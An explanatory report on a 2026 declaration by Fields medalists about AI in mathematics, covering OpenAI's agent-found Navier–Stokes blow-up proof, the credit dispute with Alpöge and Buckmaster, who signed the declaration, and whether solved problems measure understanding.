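Far from the axis, the fluid circles more slowly the farther out it is, and this outer flow needs no external force. But in the ring-shaped zone between the column and the outer flow, the two do not match. Only an external force that becomes infinite could keep this simple flow going, and the Clay problem does not allow such a force.

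The proof fills the gap with short-lived ripples called pulses. A tiny external force starts each pulse, which then grows by drawing energy from differences in speed between neighbouring parts of the fluid, until viscosity damps it. A pulse's velocity averages to zero around the ring, but the pulse still has a net effect. If the fluid moving outward spins slightly faster than average and the fluid moving inward slightly slower, both movements shift spin outward. In the same way, sin x averages to zero over a full wave, while sin² x averages to 1/2.

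This transfer of momentum replaces the infinite part of the missing force. The transfer has two components, one for the spin and one for the motion along the axis, so two families of pulses are enough. An infinite series of smaller corrections then removes the remaining errors, leaving the external force smooth even at the moment of blow-up.

### How the agents found it

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company had been training a new internal model since 28 August and considered it significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, its researchers heard a rumour that two Millennium Prize Problems had been solved, and they set the new model to work on all the open ones and a few other important problems.

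The model ran as groups of agents that could message one another, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. For the Navier–Stokes problem, OpenAI told some groups to prove statement A or B and others to prove C or D. It also assigned some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents worked on one of these for about 50 hours and proved that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up without external force.

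OpenAI had not expected this. Its staff decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler proof. They also switched to a newer version of the model during the work. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. It reached a proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents launched. To solve the problem, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that models write in. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

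GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the theorem in the Lean file is the one Clay asked about, but the theorem takes only a few lines to state.

### What specialists did with the proof

OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize. Clay could not have awarded it by December 2026 in any case, because its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians.

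Specialists began working with the proof within weeks. Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University in Shanghai set out to rewrite it in a readable form. They called OpenAI's work "a major advance" in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, 2026), which explains the spinning column and the flow around it. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (Lei and Ren, 2026) followed in November and explains the pulses. The two parts take more than 280 pages to explain a 165-page proof. Lei and Ren claim no original mathematical contribution, but they added a simpler model of the inner core and removed some intermediate steps from the corrections.

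Cao, Chi and Nie (2026), in *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, used the proof to show how common forces that cause a blow-up are. They cleared a small region in other flows and inserted a shrunken copy of OpenAI's blow-up there, so that the two motions would not interfere. They showed that, for a fluid that starts at rest, any smooth force can be changed by an arbitrarily small amount to cause a blow-up. This holds only if the measure of the change gives little weight to fine detail: in the L¹ₜHˢₓ norm, exactly when s is below 1/2.

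Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) asked in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* whether one could remove the force. They considered forces that are real analytic in space, meaning that their values in any small region determine them everywhere, as with a polynomial. A force of zero is the simplest example. Under such a force, the velocity at each moment before the blow-up must also be analytic.

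The core of OpenAI's flow is perfectly symmetric about its axis. If the velocity were analytic, the whole surrounding region would have to be symmetric too, which would rule out the pulses. Constantin and his colleagues then proved that a symmetric flow cannot blow up if its speed and its variations in space grow no faster than in OpenAI's construction. An unforced blow-up will therefore require a flow that differs from OpenAI's in at least one of these respects.

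### The credit dispute

Alpöge and Buckmaster had worked together for about a year. Buckmaster described this as a personal collaboration in which neither of their employers was involved. The main events before the declaration were:

- **15 August:** With the help of Anthropic's Claude, the pair obtain blow-ups with a smooth force for the Boussinesq and Euler equations. They finish the Lean check on 22 August and start turning the model's almost unreadable proofs into proper papers.
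- **1 September:** OpenAI hears the rumour and launches its agents.
- **3 September:** Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI that he and Alpöge have results in the area and will post them shortly. By his account, the mathematician replies the same day, asks for details to avoid competing with them and offers computing power.
- **5 September:** OpenAI's agents find the Navier–Stokes proof.
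- **6 September:** OpenAI finishes the Lean check. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at the company, and a colleague speak to Buckmaster twice.
- **7 September, just before midnight:** Buckmaster announces the pair's results and publishes a statement about OpenAI.
- **8 September:** OpenAI announces its proof about 12 hours later. Bubeck responds to Buckmaster in a press briefing and on the social network X.

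Buckmaster wrote that he was not accusing anyone, had not seen OpenAI's proof and did not know whether the company had used his data. His account still raised several serious questions about OpenAI's conduct.

#### Why OpenAI started and chose this route

Buckmaster said that OpenAI sent its first prompt only after information about his and Alpöge's work had reached the company. OpenAI largely confirms this, writing that a rumour prompted its effort and that it later realised the rumour was about the pair. But it says it believed they had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and learned only on 6 September that their result was about the Euler equations.

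Buckmaster was also suspicious of the approach, which used a smooth force. He knew of almost nobody else who was trying this on the Clay problem, and he did not think a model would arrive at the idea within days from the problem statement alone. However, the official statement allows a force in versions C and D, and OpenAI says it covered all four versions. Agents told to prove C would have had good reason to consider forces, whatever the company had heard. The work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa was also public, and OpenAI cites it in the Euler paper, so the agents could have picked up the approach without seeing any of Buckmaster's work.

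#### Whether the proofs are alike

Bubeck told reporters that OpenAI "did not use their prompt or models or proof" and that its model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means. In *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Howlett accepted that the Euler methods differed but wrote that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method to the pair's. Quanta Magazine reported that both teams had relied heavily on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

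Both reports appeared on the day of the announcement, so hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have studied the 165 pages by then. In November, Lei and Ren distinguished OpenAI's mechanism from the series of layers used in the other constructions.

| | Alpöge and Buckmaster | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Equations | Euler, without viscosity | Navier–Stokes, with viscosity |
| External force | Smooth | Smooth |
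| Source of the blow-up | An endless series of ever finer ripples | A single shrinking vortex |
| Role of the ripples | Each becomes part of the flow that amplifies the next | They supply the momentum missing around the vortex |

The proofs still share important ideas. Both choose a flow first and let the force absorb what is left over, and both use the existing flow to amplify short ripples. The second idea is older than either proof. Alpöge and colleagues trace it back at least to Jean Bourgain and Dong Li, while Lei and Ren connect OpenAI's pulses with earlier work on shearing waves and on convex integration, a technique for building solutions from rapid oscillations.

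This comparison makes it unlikely that OpenAI's model copied the pair's proof, but it is much weaker evidence about whether knowing of their progress helped OpenAI in other ways. Just believing that a problem has a solution is useful when deciding how to spend millions of dollars on computing.

#### Whether OpenAI used the pair's drafts

Alpöge and Buckmaster write that they generally put all their intermediate drafts into Codex throughout the collaboration. Buckmaster said he asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on these sessions and got no answer.

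OpenAI says in its announcement that its researchers and agents did not see any of the pair's work before its release and accessed no specific user data. The company considers it unlikely, but "cannot rule out", that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models.

Smithsonian Magazine quoted a firmer denial, that Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months" could not possibly have influenced the system, including through training. The two answers are compatible, because the denial covers only two months of a collaboration that lasted about a year. If the denial is correct, OpenAI's model could not have learned from any drafts of the August breakthrough, though it might have learned something from earlier drafts. Outsiders would need OpenAI's training records to check this.

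#### How much the staff helped

Buckmaster said OpenAI first told the pair that its model had simply been given the problem statement and had needed very little human input. He said he learned during the calls that a whole team had worked on the problem, tried easier problems first and used an enormous amount of computing power.

OpenAI's later account supports much of this. Its staff chose the problems, moved agents between them, supplied the Euler proof and arranged the exchange of ideas between groups. The company still describes the proof as the work of its system, and nothing in its account suggests that employees supplied the main mathematical ideas.

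#### What Bubeck proposed

The sharpest disagreement is about the calls of 6 September. OpenAI says it offered to make a joint announcement recognising the pair's priority, and to show them its prompts and later the proof.

According to Buckmaster, there were two proposals. In one, the pair would publish their Euler result and OpenAI would publish the Navier–Stokes result the next day. In the other, Buckmaster alone would write up the Navier–Stokes result and acknowledge that OpenAI's model had found it. He alleged that Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed as an author, and that Bubeck complained that Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Buckmaster also wrote that when he said he might go public, he was asked why he would ruin his career.

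Bubeck denied trying to strip Alpöge of credit for his own work and apologised for one remark, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed him within the hour. Part of the disagreement may be about which work they meant. Leaving Alpöge off a paper about OpenAI's own theorem would not have removed his credit for the Euler result, but it would have treated two equal collaborators differently because one worked at Anthropic. Alpöge was not on the calls, so the public record rests largely on the accounts of people directly involved in the quarrel.

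OpenAI does not dispute that Alpöge and Buckmaster solved the forced Euler problem first, and it congratulated them. Buckmaster wrote that if OpenAI's model had closed the gap to Navier–Stokes, that was remarkable, and the company should say so loudly and "with the history intact".

The 8 September version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper has 16 references, none of them to work by Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa, even though its history section discusses other people's work with forced equations. Fefferman called these two Spanish mathematicians the heroes of the story. The difference between the methods partly excuses the omission, but a specialist would expect a paper on forced blow-up to mention the mathematicians who made it a serious line of research. Lei and Ren's version does mention them.

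### Did these events prompt the declaration?

The best evidence for a link is the timing. Tao said on his blog that the declaration grew out of the 25 medalists' discussions over the past week, according to 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告：AI与数学正在出现“严重错位”* (2026). Buckmaster's statement and OpenAI's announcement both came in the week before 11 September. When Tao invited others on Mastodon to sign, he did not name the Navier–Stokes problem but recommended an article in *The Economist* about top mathematicians' outrage at OpenAI's methods.

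The medalists' complaints about haste, missing citations and attribution also closely match that week's events. In the preceding days, OpenAI had published a major proof three days after finding it and had not cited two important predecessors. Buckmaster had publicly asked whether the company had benefited from his drafts.

But the Leiden Declaration had already made most of these complaints in June, and Tao had described the central conflict in his July lecture. The medalists could have written most of the declaration without the Navier–Stokes result.

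Without that week's events, it is harder to explain why the medalists would have issued a declaration in the second week of September. OpenAI's ten results of 1 August had also caused discontent, but almost six weeks passed without a joint statement from them. Then a Millennium problem was solved, a public quarrel over credit broke out, and 25 medalists agreed on a text within days. These events very probably determined when the declaration appeared, and probably also made haste and attribution more prominent in it.

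The announcement on 8 September may not have been the first trigger. A week of discussion before 11 September would have begun around the 4th, four days before OpenAI said anything publicly. By then, rumours of a major result were spreading among colleagues, and some versions mentioned Alpöge. Tao was already proposing to put some categories of problem off limits to AI. Some of the medalists may therefore have started talking because of the rumours, then found that events had made their case more urgent.

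The quarrel may also have mattered more than the theorem. Alpöge and Buckmaster's own papers had some of the faults that the medalists describe. Buckmaster apologised for the quality of all three and called the one on the Euler equations "AI slop". The pair had wanted to spend weeks making the proofs readable before publishing, and he blamed outside pressure for the rush. He had also planned a quite different announcement, in which he would say that a mathematician and a language model could now do such work in a month, and that his colleagues needed a serious, unhurried discussion of how to train students, assign credit and decide which problems deserve a person's time.

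## Who signed, who did not, and how was the declaration organised?

The 25 initial signatories are about half of all living Fields medalists, and they include nearly everyone who won the medal between 2006 and 2022. They agreed on the text in about a week, then invited others to sign. Nearly 8,000 people had done so by 22 September.

### The initial signatories

Tao published the names with the year of each medal. The table adds the other winners from the same period, including the three from 2026 whom The Aperiodical (2026) lists alongside Yu Deng.

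| Year | Initial signatories | Other medalists |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Pierre Deligne | Charles Fefferman, Gregory Margulis, Daniel Quillen (died 2011) |
| 1982 | None | Alain Connes, William Thurston (died 2012), Shing-Tung Yau |
| 1986 | Simon Donaldson | Gerd Faltings, Michael Freedman |
| 1990 | Shigefumi Mori | Vladimir Drinfeld, Vaughan Jones (died 2020), Edward Witten |
| 1994 | Pierre-Louis Lions, Efim Zelmanov | Jean Bourgain (died 2018), Jean-Christophe Yoccoz (died 2016) |
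| 1998 | Maxim Kontsevich, Curt McMullen | Richard Borcherds, Timothy Gowers |
| 2002 | None | Laurent Lafforgue, Vladimir Voevodsky (died 2017) |
| 2006 | Andrei Okounkov, Terence Tao, Wendelin Werner | Grigori Perelman (declined the medal) |
| 2010 | Elon Lindenstrauss, Ngô Bảo Châu, Stanislav Smirnov, Cédric Villani | None |
| 2014 | Artur Avila, Manjul Bhargava, Martin Hairer | Maryam Mirzakhani (died 2017) |
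| 2018 | Caucher Birkar, Alessio Figalli, Peter Scholze | Akshay Venkatesh |
| 2022 | Hugo Duminil-Copin, June Huh, James Maynard, Maryna Viazovska | None |
| 2026 | Yu Deng | John Pardon, Jacob Tsimerman, Hong Wang |

The 25 signatories make up at least 52% of living Fields medalists. The IMU awarded 68 medals from 1936 to 2026, counting the one Perelman declined. At least 20 of the winners had died by September 2026 (the seven marked in the table and 13 of the 20 who won between 1936 and 1974), which leaves at most 48 alive.

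Recent medalists were much more likely to sign than older ones. Of the 19 living winners from 2006 to 2022, 17 signed, including all four medalists of 2010, the three surviving medalists of 2014 and all four of 2022. The two who did not were "Perelman, who left professional mathematics years ago, and Venkatesh. Only seven of the 25 or so living winners from before 2006 signed, and none from before 1978. Some of these older medalists are in their nineties and may have been hard to reach in a week. The younger medalists are also more likely to be supervising doctoral students now, and so to see AI's effects on them directly.

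The newest medalists break the pattern, since only Deng signed out of four.

Viazovska is the only woman among the 25. This is mostly because only three women have won the medal: Mirzakhani, Viazovska and Wang.

### How the medalists organised it

The declaration grew out of about a week of discussion among the medalists. Tao regretted that they had not consulted more widely, but they considered the situation too urgent to wait.

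The medalists therefore wrote their own text with some of the haste they criticise in AI companies. Haste does less harm to a nine-paragraph statement of opinion than to a 165-page proof, but it meant that thousands of mathematicians could endorse the declaration without having had a chance to change it. More consultation might have produced some of the practical recommendations that critics found missing.

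Nobody has publicly claimed to have drafted the text. In his announcement, Tao does not name an author or say who runs the Math and AI website. Proofs and Prompts, a blog about mathematics and AI, describes all 25 medalists as co-authors, and Hairer uses "we" when describing the declaration's conclusions. Maddmaths!'s *Appello delle medaglie Fields* (2026) introduces an Italian translation. Part of the page's description still refers to 24 medalists, perhaps because the last one joined shortly before publication, or perhaps by mistake.

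The release took some planning. Maynard gave a short video interview, and someone must have contacted *Le Monde* and *The Economist* before 11 September, since both had pieces ready that day. The letter's purpose, according to Maddmaths!, was to raise awareness among mathematicians and stimulate discussion.

### The later signatures

By 16 September the declaration's website listed more than 7,200 signatories, according to Doğan's reply in Proofs and Prompts. The latest available figure is "nearly 8000", which Hairer (2026) gave on 22 September in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*.

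These figures work out to about 1,400 signatures a day for the first five days, then about 130 a day for the next six. Most people who wanted to sign apparently did so in those first five days.

Hairer describes the signatories as mathematicians, and they include people early in their careers, such as Naomi Sweeting, an assistant professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Thousands of people cared enough about the issue to sign. But people choose whether to sign an open list, and those who disagree have nowhere to record their disagreement, so the total is weak evidence of what share of the profession agrees.

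### The medalists who did not sign

The missing medalists did not necessarily oppose the declaration. Some may not have heard about it in time, some may dislike open letters, and others may have added their names to the public list later.

Gowers explained that he did not sign chiefly because he does not fully share the declaration's view of what mathematics is for. But he agreed with much of the text and wrote that he was not joining "some opposing camp". He worried that mathematicians might become bitterly divided. Tao published Gowers's explanation on his own blog the same day. Gowers had also responded to the Leiden Declaration with a blog post instead of signing it.

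Gowers also described his links to OpenAI, hoping readers would not dismiss his argument because of them. He knows people in its mathematics group, has had access to some models before release, usually by a few days, and gets free access to the most expensive versions. OpenAI has never paid him. He leads a group in Cambridge that tries to get computers to prove theorems by studying how humans do it. LLMs have removed one of the main motivations for that work, so he regards this as more a reason to oppose AI than to support it.

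Tsimerman, whom Gowers names as another non-signatory, has a much stronger connection as a member of OpenAI's safety team, so his absence is unsurprising.

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (2026), or AGMAI, which formed ten days after the declaration, is better evidence that signing did not divide the medalists into two sides. OpenAI had responded to the declaration by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. With OpenAI's agreement, the mathematicians set up an independent body instead and invited others to join. Three of its nine unpaid members are Fields medalists: Hairer, who signed the declaration, and Gowers and Witten, who did not. In their announcement, all nine wrote that recent events raised urgent questions about how to support deep human understanding of mathematics, which is close to the declaration's main concern.

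### Tao's change of view

Tao's signature attracted the most attention because he had done more than any other leading mathematician to encourage colleagues to try AI. Doğan recalled in Proofs and Prompts that Quanta Magazine had called Tao the "evangelist for AI in mathematics".

Tao was cautious about AI at first. In September 2024 he tested OpenAI's o1 model on difficult problems and compared the experience to advising a graduate student who was "mediocre, but not completely incompetent". In *Two dire warnings*, Marcus (2026) recalls an interview from that autumn in which Tao doubted o1's abilities but was optimistic about humans and machines working together. Over the following year or so, Tao began using AI regularly. According to OpenAI's March article *Terence Tao* (2026), he was using ChatGPT to produce code and images for his research, including a paper on the prime factors of consecutive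 integers. Its headline described AI as "ready for primetime" in mathematics and theoretical physics.

That month OpenAI also posted *Event Replay* (2026), a recording of Tao in conversation with its chief research officer, Mark Chen. In late May the company released the promotional video in which Tao praised its products' potential to support research. Harris called Tao "a very generous person" in The Star, but thought it unhealthy to keep turning to him.

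Tao's public doubts grew over the next three months. When he endorsed the Leiden Declaration in June, he wrote that mathematicians should have been discussing its questions systematically years ago. In his July lecture he warned that AI could separate solving problems from the other goals of mathematics.

On 3 September Tao applied this worry to the Navier–Stokes problem, which he has worked on himself. He wrote that until recently it had been on track to become one of the best examples of AI-assisted success, with AI tools helping to solve the problem and to prepare the next round of progress in the field. He now saw an increasingly realistic alternative, in which a mostly AI-generated solution "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". Since the answer has little practical use, a solution that taught mathematicians nothing would have few other benefits.

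OpenAI announced its solution five days later. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted on 9 September, Tao wrote that "even the rumor of someone working on a problem" could now set off a massive AI effort to solve it. Researchers might respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves, which would reverse centuries of open science.

Tao also returned to the video that day in a comment on his blog. In *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, Howlett (2026) reports that Tao looked back on "that infamous advertisement" with mixed feelings and said the situation had become much worse. He said companies were increasingly focused on racing to build extremely powerful, autonomous AI systems "regardless of their actual value to society".

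The word "autonomous" helps to explain the change. Tao had promoted AI as an assistant for mathematicians, but in September he was alarmed that a company had set thousands of agents on a problem with little involvement from the people who study it. His opinion of the companies had changed much more than his opinion of the tool. When he posted AGMAI's announcement on his blog on 21 September, he noted that AI had converted the file. Lausson reported that in November Tao was urging mathematicians to change how they judge one another, because AI produces proofs faster than people can understand them.

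Doğan thinks the earlier enthusiasm makes the declaration look naïve. This is a fair criticism of anyone who expected companies to share mathematicians' goals, but it doesn't count against Tao's complaint about what the companies did afterwards.

### Other signatories' links with AI

Before signing the September declaration, Hairer helped design First Proof, a set of research problems for testing AI models that OpenAI and DeepMind attempted in February 2026. After signing, he joined AGMAI. He wrote that it would be "rather hypocritical" to call on companies to address these issues and then refuse the first chance to talk to them. He added that members have signed nothing that limits what they say in public, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements.

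Villani led work on a national AI strategy for the French government in 2018, when he was a member of parliament. Vernet (2026) reports in *Cédric Villani salue l'IA* that, less than a month after the declaration, he called AI a mathematical revolution without precedent in four centuries. He still distinguished fast calculation from understanding, so his remark did not contradict the text he had signed.

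Scholze is at the other extreme. In his endorsement of the Leiden Declaration, which The Next Web quoted, he said that he thinks about mathematics without AI and generally avoids reading AI-generated text. A declaration signed only by people like him would be easier to dismiss as dislike of the technology.

### How much weight the names carry

Fields medalists know from experience what mathematicians learn from a proof, how long it takes to absorb one, and what a paper should explain and cite. When 25 of them write that hasty announcements fall short of these standards, they give strong evidence about the standards but weaker evidence about how often companies break them. Finding that out requires reading the companies' papers.

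The signatories have considerable but not final authority on what mathematics is for. Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, disagrees with them. The medalists discussed the matter together and then signed a single short text, so their 25 signatures are not independent judgements. Some of them probably care much more about certain paragraphs than others.

The medalists also have a personal stake. Several of them became famous by solving celebrated problems, as Viazovska did by finding the densest way to pack spheres in eight dimensions. Readers could admire their honesty in calling such achievements "only a tool and proxy", or suspect them of playing down a skill just as machines acquire it. Readers can't tell which is right from the signatures, so they need to judge the claim by its arguments.

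The signatories have no special expertise on other professions or society as a whole. Economists and people in those professions are better placed to judge whether AI will separate work from understanding there. Winning a Fields Medal does not make someone much better at forecasting AI either. Gowers had always known that LLMs might overtake his group's approach to proving theorems, but he writes that the speed surprised them.

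## Is solving problems only a proxy for understanding?

The signatories' central argument is that a solved problem used to be evidence of new insight, and that AI is making this evidence unreliable. If they are right, counting solutions will no longer measure the insight mathematicians want.

### Why a solution used to be good evidence

Mathematicians cannot observe understanding directly, so they have relied on solutions, which they can check. A solution is stronger evidence of a new idea when it would have been less likely without one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mathematician with a deep new idea about a problem has a 1 in 10 chance of solving it, and a mathematician without one has a 1 in 10,000 chance. By Bayes' rule, a solution then multiplies the odds that its author had a new idea by 1,000. If everybody has a model that solves the problem half the time, whatever its user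 understands, that factor falls to about 1, and a solution is almost no evidence that any person had a new idea.

David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, made the same argument in spring 2026 in *The fall of the theorem economy*. Because people found proofs so difficult, he wrote, they could make progress only by patiently building new concepts. A solution to a big conjecture was therefore like "a cryptographic proof" that somebody had built a new concept, since it was easy to check and very hard to fake.

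Bessis's own career is an example. He became well known for solving the K(π,1) conjecture for finite complex reflection groups, a classical problem in his field. He thinks his better work was a pair of definitions in a paper he never submitted to a journal. One of them was the "magic ingredient" in the solution, so colleagues who rewarded the solution were indirectly rewarding the definition.

Problems also help people find such concepts. Bessis quotes Scholze, who cares most about definitions but says nobody can find the right ones by pure thought. A mathematician has to look for problems that cannot be solved without a new concept.

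In his July lecture, Tao said that mathematicians used to focus on results and pay little attention to the process. The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) quotes him as saying that this worked "until we figured out a way to automate outcomes without process".

An AI proof can still contain new ideas. In *Nature*, Castelvecchi (2026) reported that mathematicians had begun to see glimpses of original thought in AI solutions, such as the one to Erdős Problem 1196, where the tools made surprising connections between subfields. But readers can no longer infer from the existence of a proof that somebody has had a new idea, so they have to look for the idea in the proof itself.

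### Which form of Goodhart's law applies

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The British economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation in 1975 about statistics that governments use to steer the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave it this wording.

A measure can fail in several ways. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, who write about AI safety, distinguished four in 2018:

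| Form | Why the measure fails | Example in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure was always imperfect, so the top scores partly reflect luck | Someone solves a problem because a colleague happened to mention the right paper |
| Extremal | The measure tracked the goal only within the usual range | The number of solutions rises far beyond anything in the past |
| Causal | Somebody raises the measure by a route that bypasses the goal | A model finds a proof and nobody learns from it |
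| Adversarial | Somebody with a different aim exploits the measure | A company solves famous problems to impress investors |

The causal form fits the medalists' argument best. Understanding used to produce solutions, but producing solutions by other means will not necessarily create understanding, just as pushing a barometer's needle to "fair" does not stop the rain.

The adversarial form of Goodhart's law is closer to what the medalists say about the companies. Benjamin Collas, a mathematician at Kyoto University, applied the law to AI results in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), three weeks before the medalists began their discussions. In his view, the companies produce the measure and have a financial reason to inflate it. He pointed out that OpenAI published the cost of its ten successes in August but not the number of attempts, which makes it hard to judge how capable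 the model was.

But Collas was writing about solved problems as a measure of what AI can do, while the medalists are concerned with them as a measure of what people understand. Honest benchmarking would not make solved problems a better measure of understanding, because a company's model can pass a fair test of its ability and still leave mathematicians with no new insight.

Ending benchmarking would not make solving problems a reliable proxy for understanding either. In an October 2026 post reproduced by Planet Musings (2026), a collection of science blogs, an anonymous mathematician on the tenure track, the trial period before a permanent post at an American university, described solving enough open problems with GPT Pro in one month for ten papers that semester, and called this "clearly wrong". The mathematician was not trying to impress investors, but paper counts had still stopped showing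 how much work or thought had gone into the papers. The medalists blame the companies' push, but the proxy would also fail if ordinary mathematicians used the same tools to do their jobs.

### Thurston's essay

The idea that mathematicians produce understanding is much older than language models. Its best-known defence is *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) by the American geometer William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had worried that some mathematicians, including Thurston, were announcing results without full proofs, and had suggested recognising speculation and proof as separate roles.

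Thurston thought the right question was how mathematicians "advance human understanding of mathematics", and that how they prove theorems was only part of the answer. He compared counting theorems to a common mistake by people new to computers, who print out the first 10,000 primes and then find that they wanted to understand something about primes rather than have a list of them.

Thurston used the derivative, the basic concept of calculus, to explain what he meant by understanding. The derivative of x² at x = 3 is 6. A student can get this from the rule that x² becomes 2x. The same 6 is also the slope of the curve at that point and the rate at which x² is growing there. It can also be used to estimate nearby values. Moving x from 3 to 3.01 should add about 6 × 0.01, or 0.06, to x², and 3.01² is 9.0601. Thurston listed seven such ways of thinking about the derivative and remembered absorbing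 each of them as something new. He warned that the differences between them begin to disappear when people translate them into formal definitions. A complete Lean file can therefore omit most of what a good teacher would want to explain.

The declaration contrasts mass production with "breathing life into new ideas". The medalists may have borrowed this language from Thurston, who wrote in 2010 that mathematics exists only in a living community that "breathes life into ideas both old and new". *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) quotes the line.

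Thurston wrote more than 30 years ago that comprehension was the point of mathematics, when he considered formal proofs by computer out of reach. Mathematicians therefore did not invent the idea in 2026 to protect their pride, though Bessis admits that saying it just as machines learn to prove theorems can look like "an all-too-convenient excuse".

They didn't live by it either. Thurston complained that his colleagues put too much emphasis on "theorem-credits", the status people gain by proving theorems. Bessis quotes G. H. Hardy, a leading English mathematician of the early 20th century, who called exposition "work for second-rate minds".

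Thurston was also defending himself against criticism of his own work. According to *Mathematical Illustration* (2026), people who quote the essay often forget this, and forget that he never fully published the proof in question. Jaffe and Quinn, in *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, praised his vision but thought he had steered the discussion away from the need for a reliable written record.

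Their quarrel was almost the reverse of the present one. Thurston understood a great deal but, according to his critics, wrote down too little proof, whereas an AI proof in Lean is written out in full but possibly understood by nobody. Thurston's essay still applies, because he wrote that even if one person could prove all the theorems within reach, "they are wasted if nobody else learns them". But he also accepted that people sometimes need a result only to quote it and rely on it, which makes him more moderate on this point than the medalists, who call solving problems "only" a tool and proxy.

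### Learning from a problem without solving it

Gowers's childhood attempt on Fermat's Last Theorem shows that a problem can be a good tool even when nobody solves it. If a gap between neighbouring cubes were itself a cube, the theorem would be false, so he looked for a reason why none of them is:

| n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n³ | 1 | 8 | 27 | 64 | 125 | 216 |
| Gap to the next cube | 7 | 19 | 37 | 61 | 91 | |
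| Increase in the gap | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 | | |
| Increase in that increase | 6 | 6 | 6 | | | |

None of these gaps is a cube. The next one, 127, is just 2 more than the cube 125. The table doesn't suggest why none of them is a cube, but its last row is constant.

Algebra, which Gowers did not yet know how to use for this, explains the constant:

- The gap is (n + 1)³ − n³ = 3n² + 3n + 1.
- The increase in the gap is 6n + 6.
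- The increase in that is 6.

Each step lowers the highest power of n by one and multiplies its coefficient by the old power, so n³ ends at 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. Fourth powers need one more step and end at 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. Differentiation in calculus follows the same pattern, turning x³ into 3x², then 6x, then 6.

Gowers therefore found a general fact about polynomials while failing to prove anything about Fermat's problem. His finding would not add to a count of solved problems. He did not know that Leonhard Euler had settled the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier, but the exercise was still useful to him, and it would have been just as useful if the earlier proof had come from an AI. An AI proof might, however, make people less eager to try, especially research students who hope to publish what they find.

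Peter Sarnak of Princeton used failure in the same way when he supervised Tsimerman. In Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), Tsimerman recalls that when he spent months on a hard problem and reported that he had got nowhere, Sarnak said "Great" and gave him another. Sarnak wanted him to learn where the difficulties were. One of the problems was the André–Oort conjecture, which concerns special points in certain geometric spaces. Tsimerman and two colleagues proved it in 2021.

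### Two solutions that few people could absorb

The four-colour theorem is the best-known challenge to the medalists' phrase "a certain sign", and the way Appel and Haken proved it shows why.

Appel and Haken argued by contradiction. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest such map. It cannot contain a country with only three neighbours. If it did, one could remove that country, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the country back in a colour that its three neighbours do not use. Other patterns are much harder to rule out. Appel and Haken drew up a long list of them and showed that the smallest map would have to contain at least one. They then used a computer to check that it could not contain any of them.

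People understood the strategy of the four-colour proof, but nobody could take in all the checks. Thurston thought the controversy that followed had little to do with doubts about the theorem. Mathematicians knew that four colours were enough but still wanted to understand why.

Earlier failures had arguably taught mathematicians more. Alfred Kempe published a flawed proof of the four colour theorem in 1879. Percy Heawood found the mistake in 1890 and used the sound part of the argument to prove that five colours are always enough. Kempe's method of swapping two colours along a chain of countries became a standard technique, which Appel and Haken also used. Trying to solve the problem was an excellent way to develop new ideas for about a century, but the eventual solution was a fairly weak sign of new insight.

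The theorem has still been useful to people who have never checked its proof. In 1993 Neil Robertson, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas used it to prove a case of Hadwiger's conjecture, which extends the colouring question from maps to more general networks.

The classification of finite simple groups is a different kind of challenge. A finite simple group does not break down into smaller groups, much as a prime does not factor into smaller numbers. The classification is the theorem that every such group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. About a hundred mathematicians proved it over several decades, in hundreds of papers. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the last important gap in 2004.

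In his reply to the medalists, Nguyen uses the classification as an example of a human proof too large for any one person to fully absorb. But the mathematicians who wrote it understood their own parts, and the work produced many ideas. The largest of the 26 exceptions, the Monster, led to a surprising discovery. As Bessis recounts, John McKay noticed that 196,883, which appears in the study of the Monster, is one less than 196,884, which appears in the apparently unrelated study of modular forms. Richard Borcherds received a Fields Medal in 1998 for proving that this was not a coincidence.

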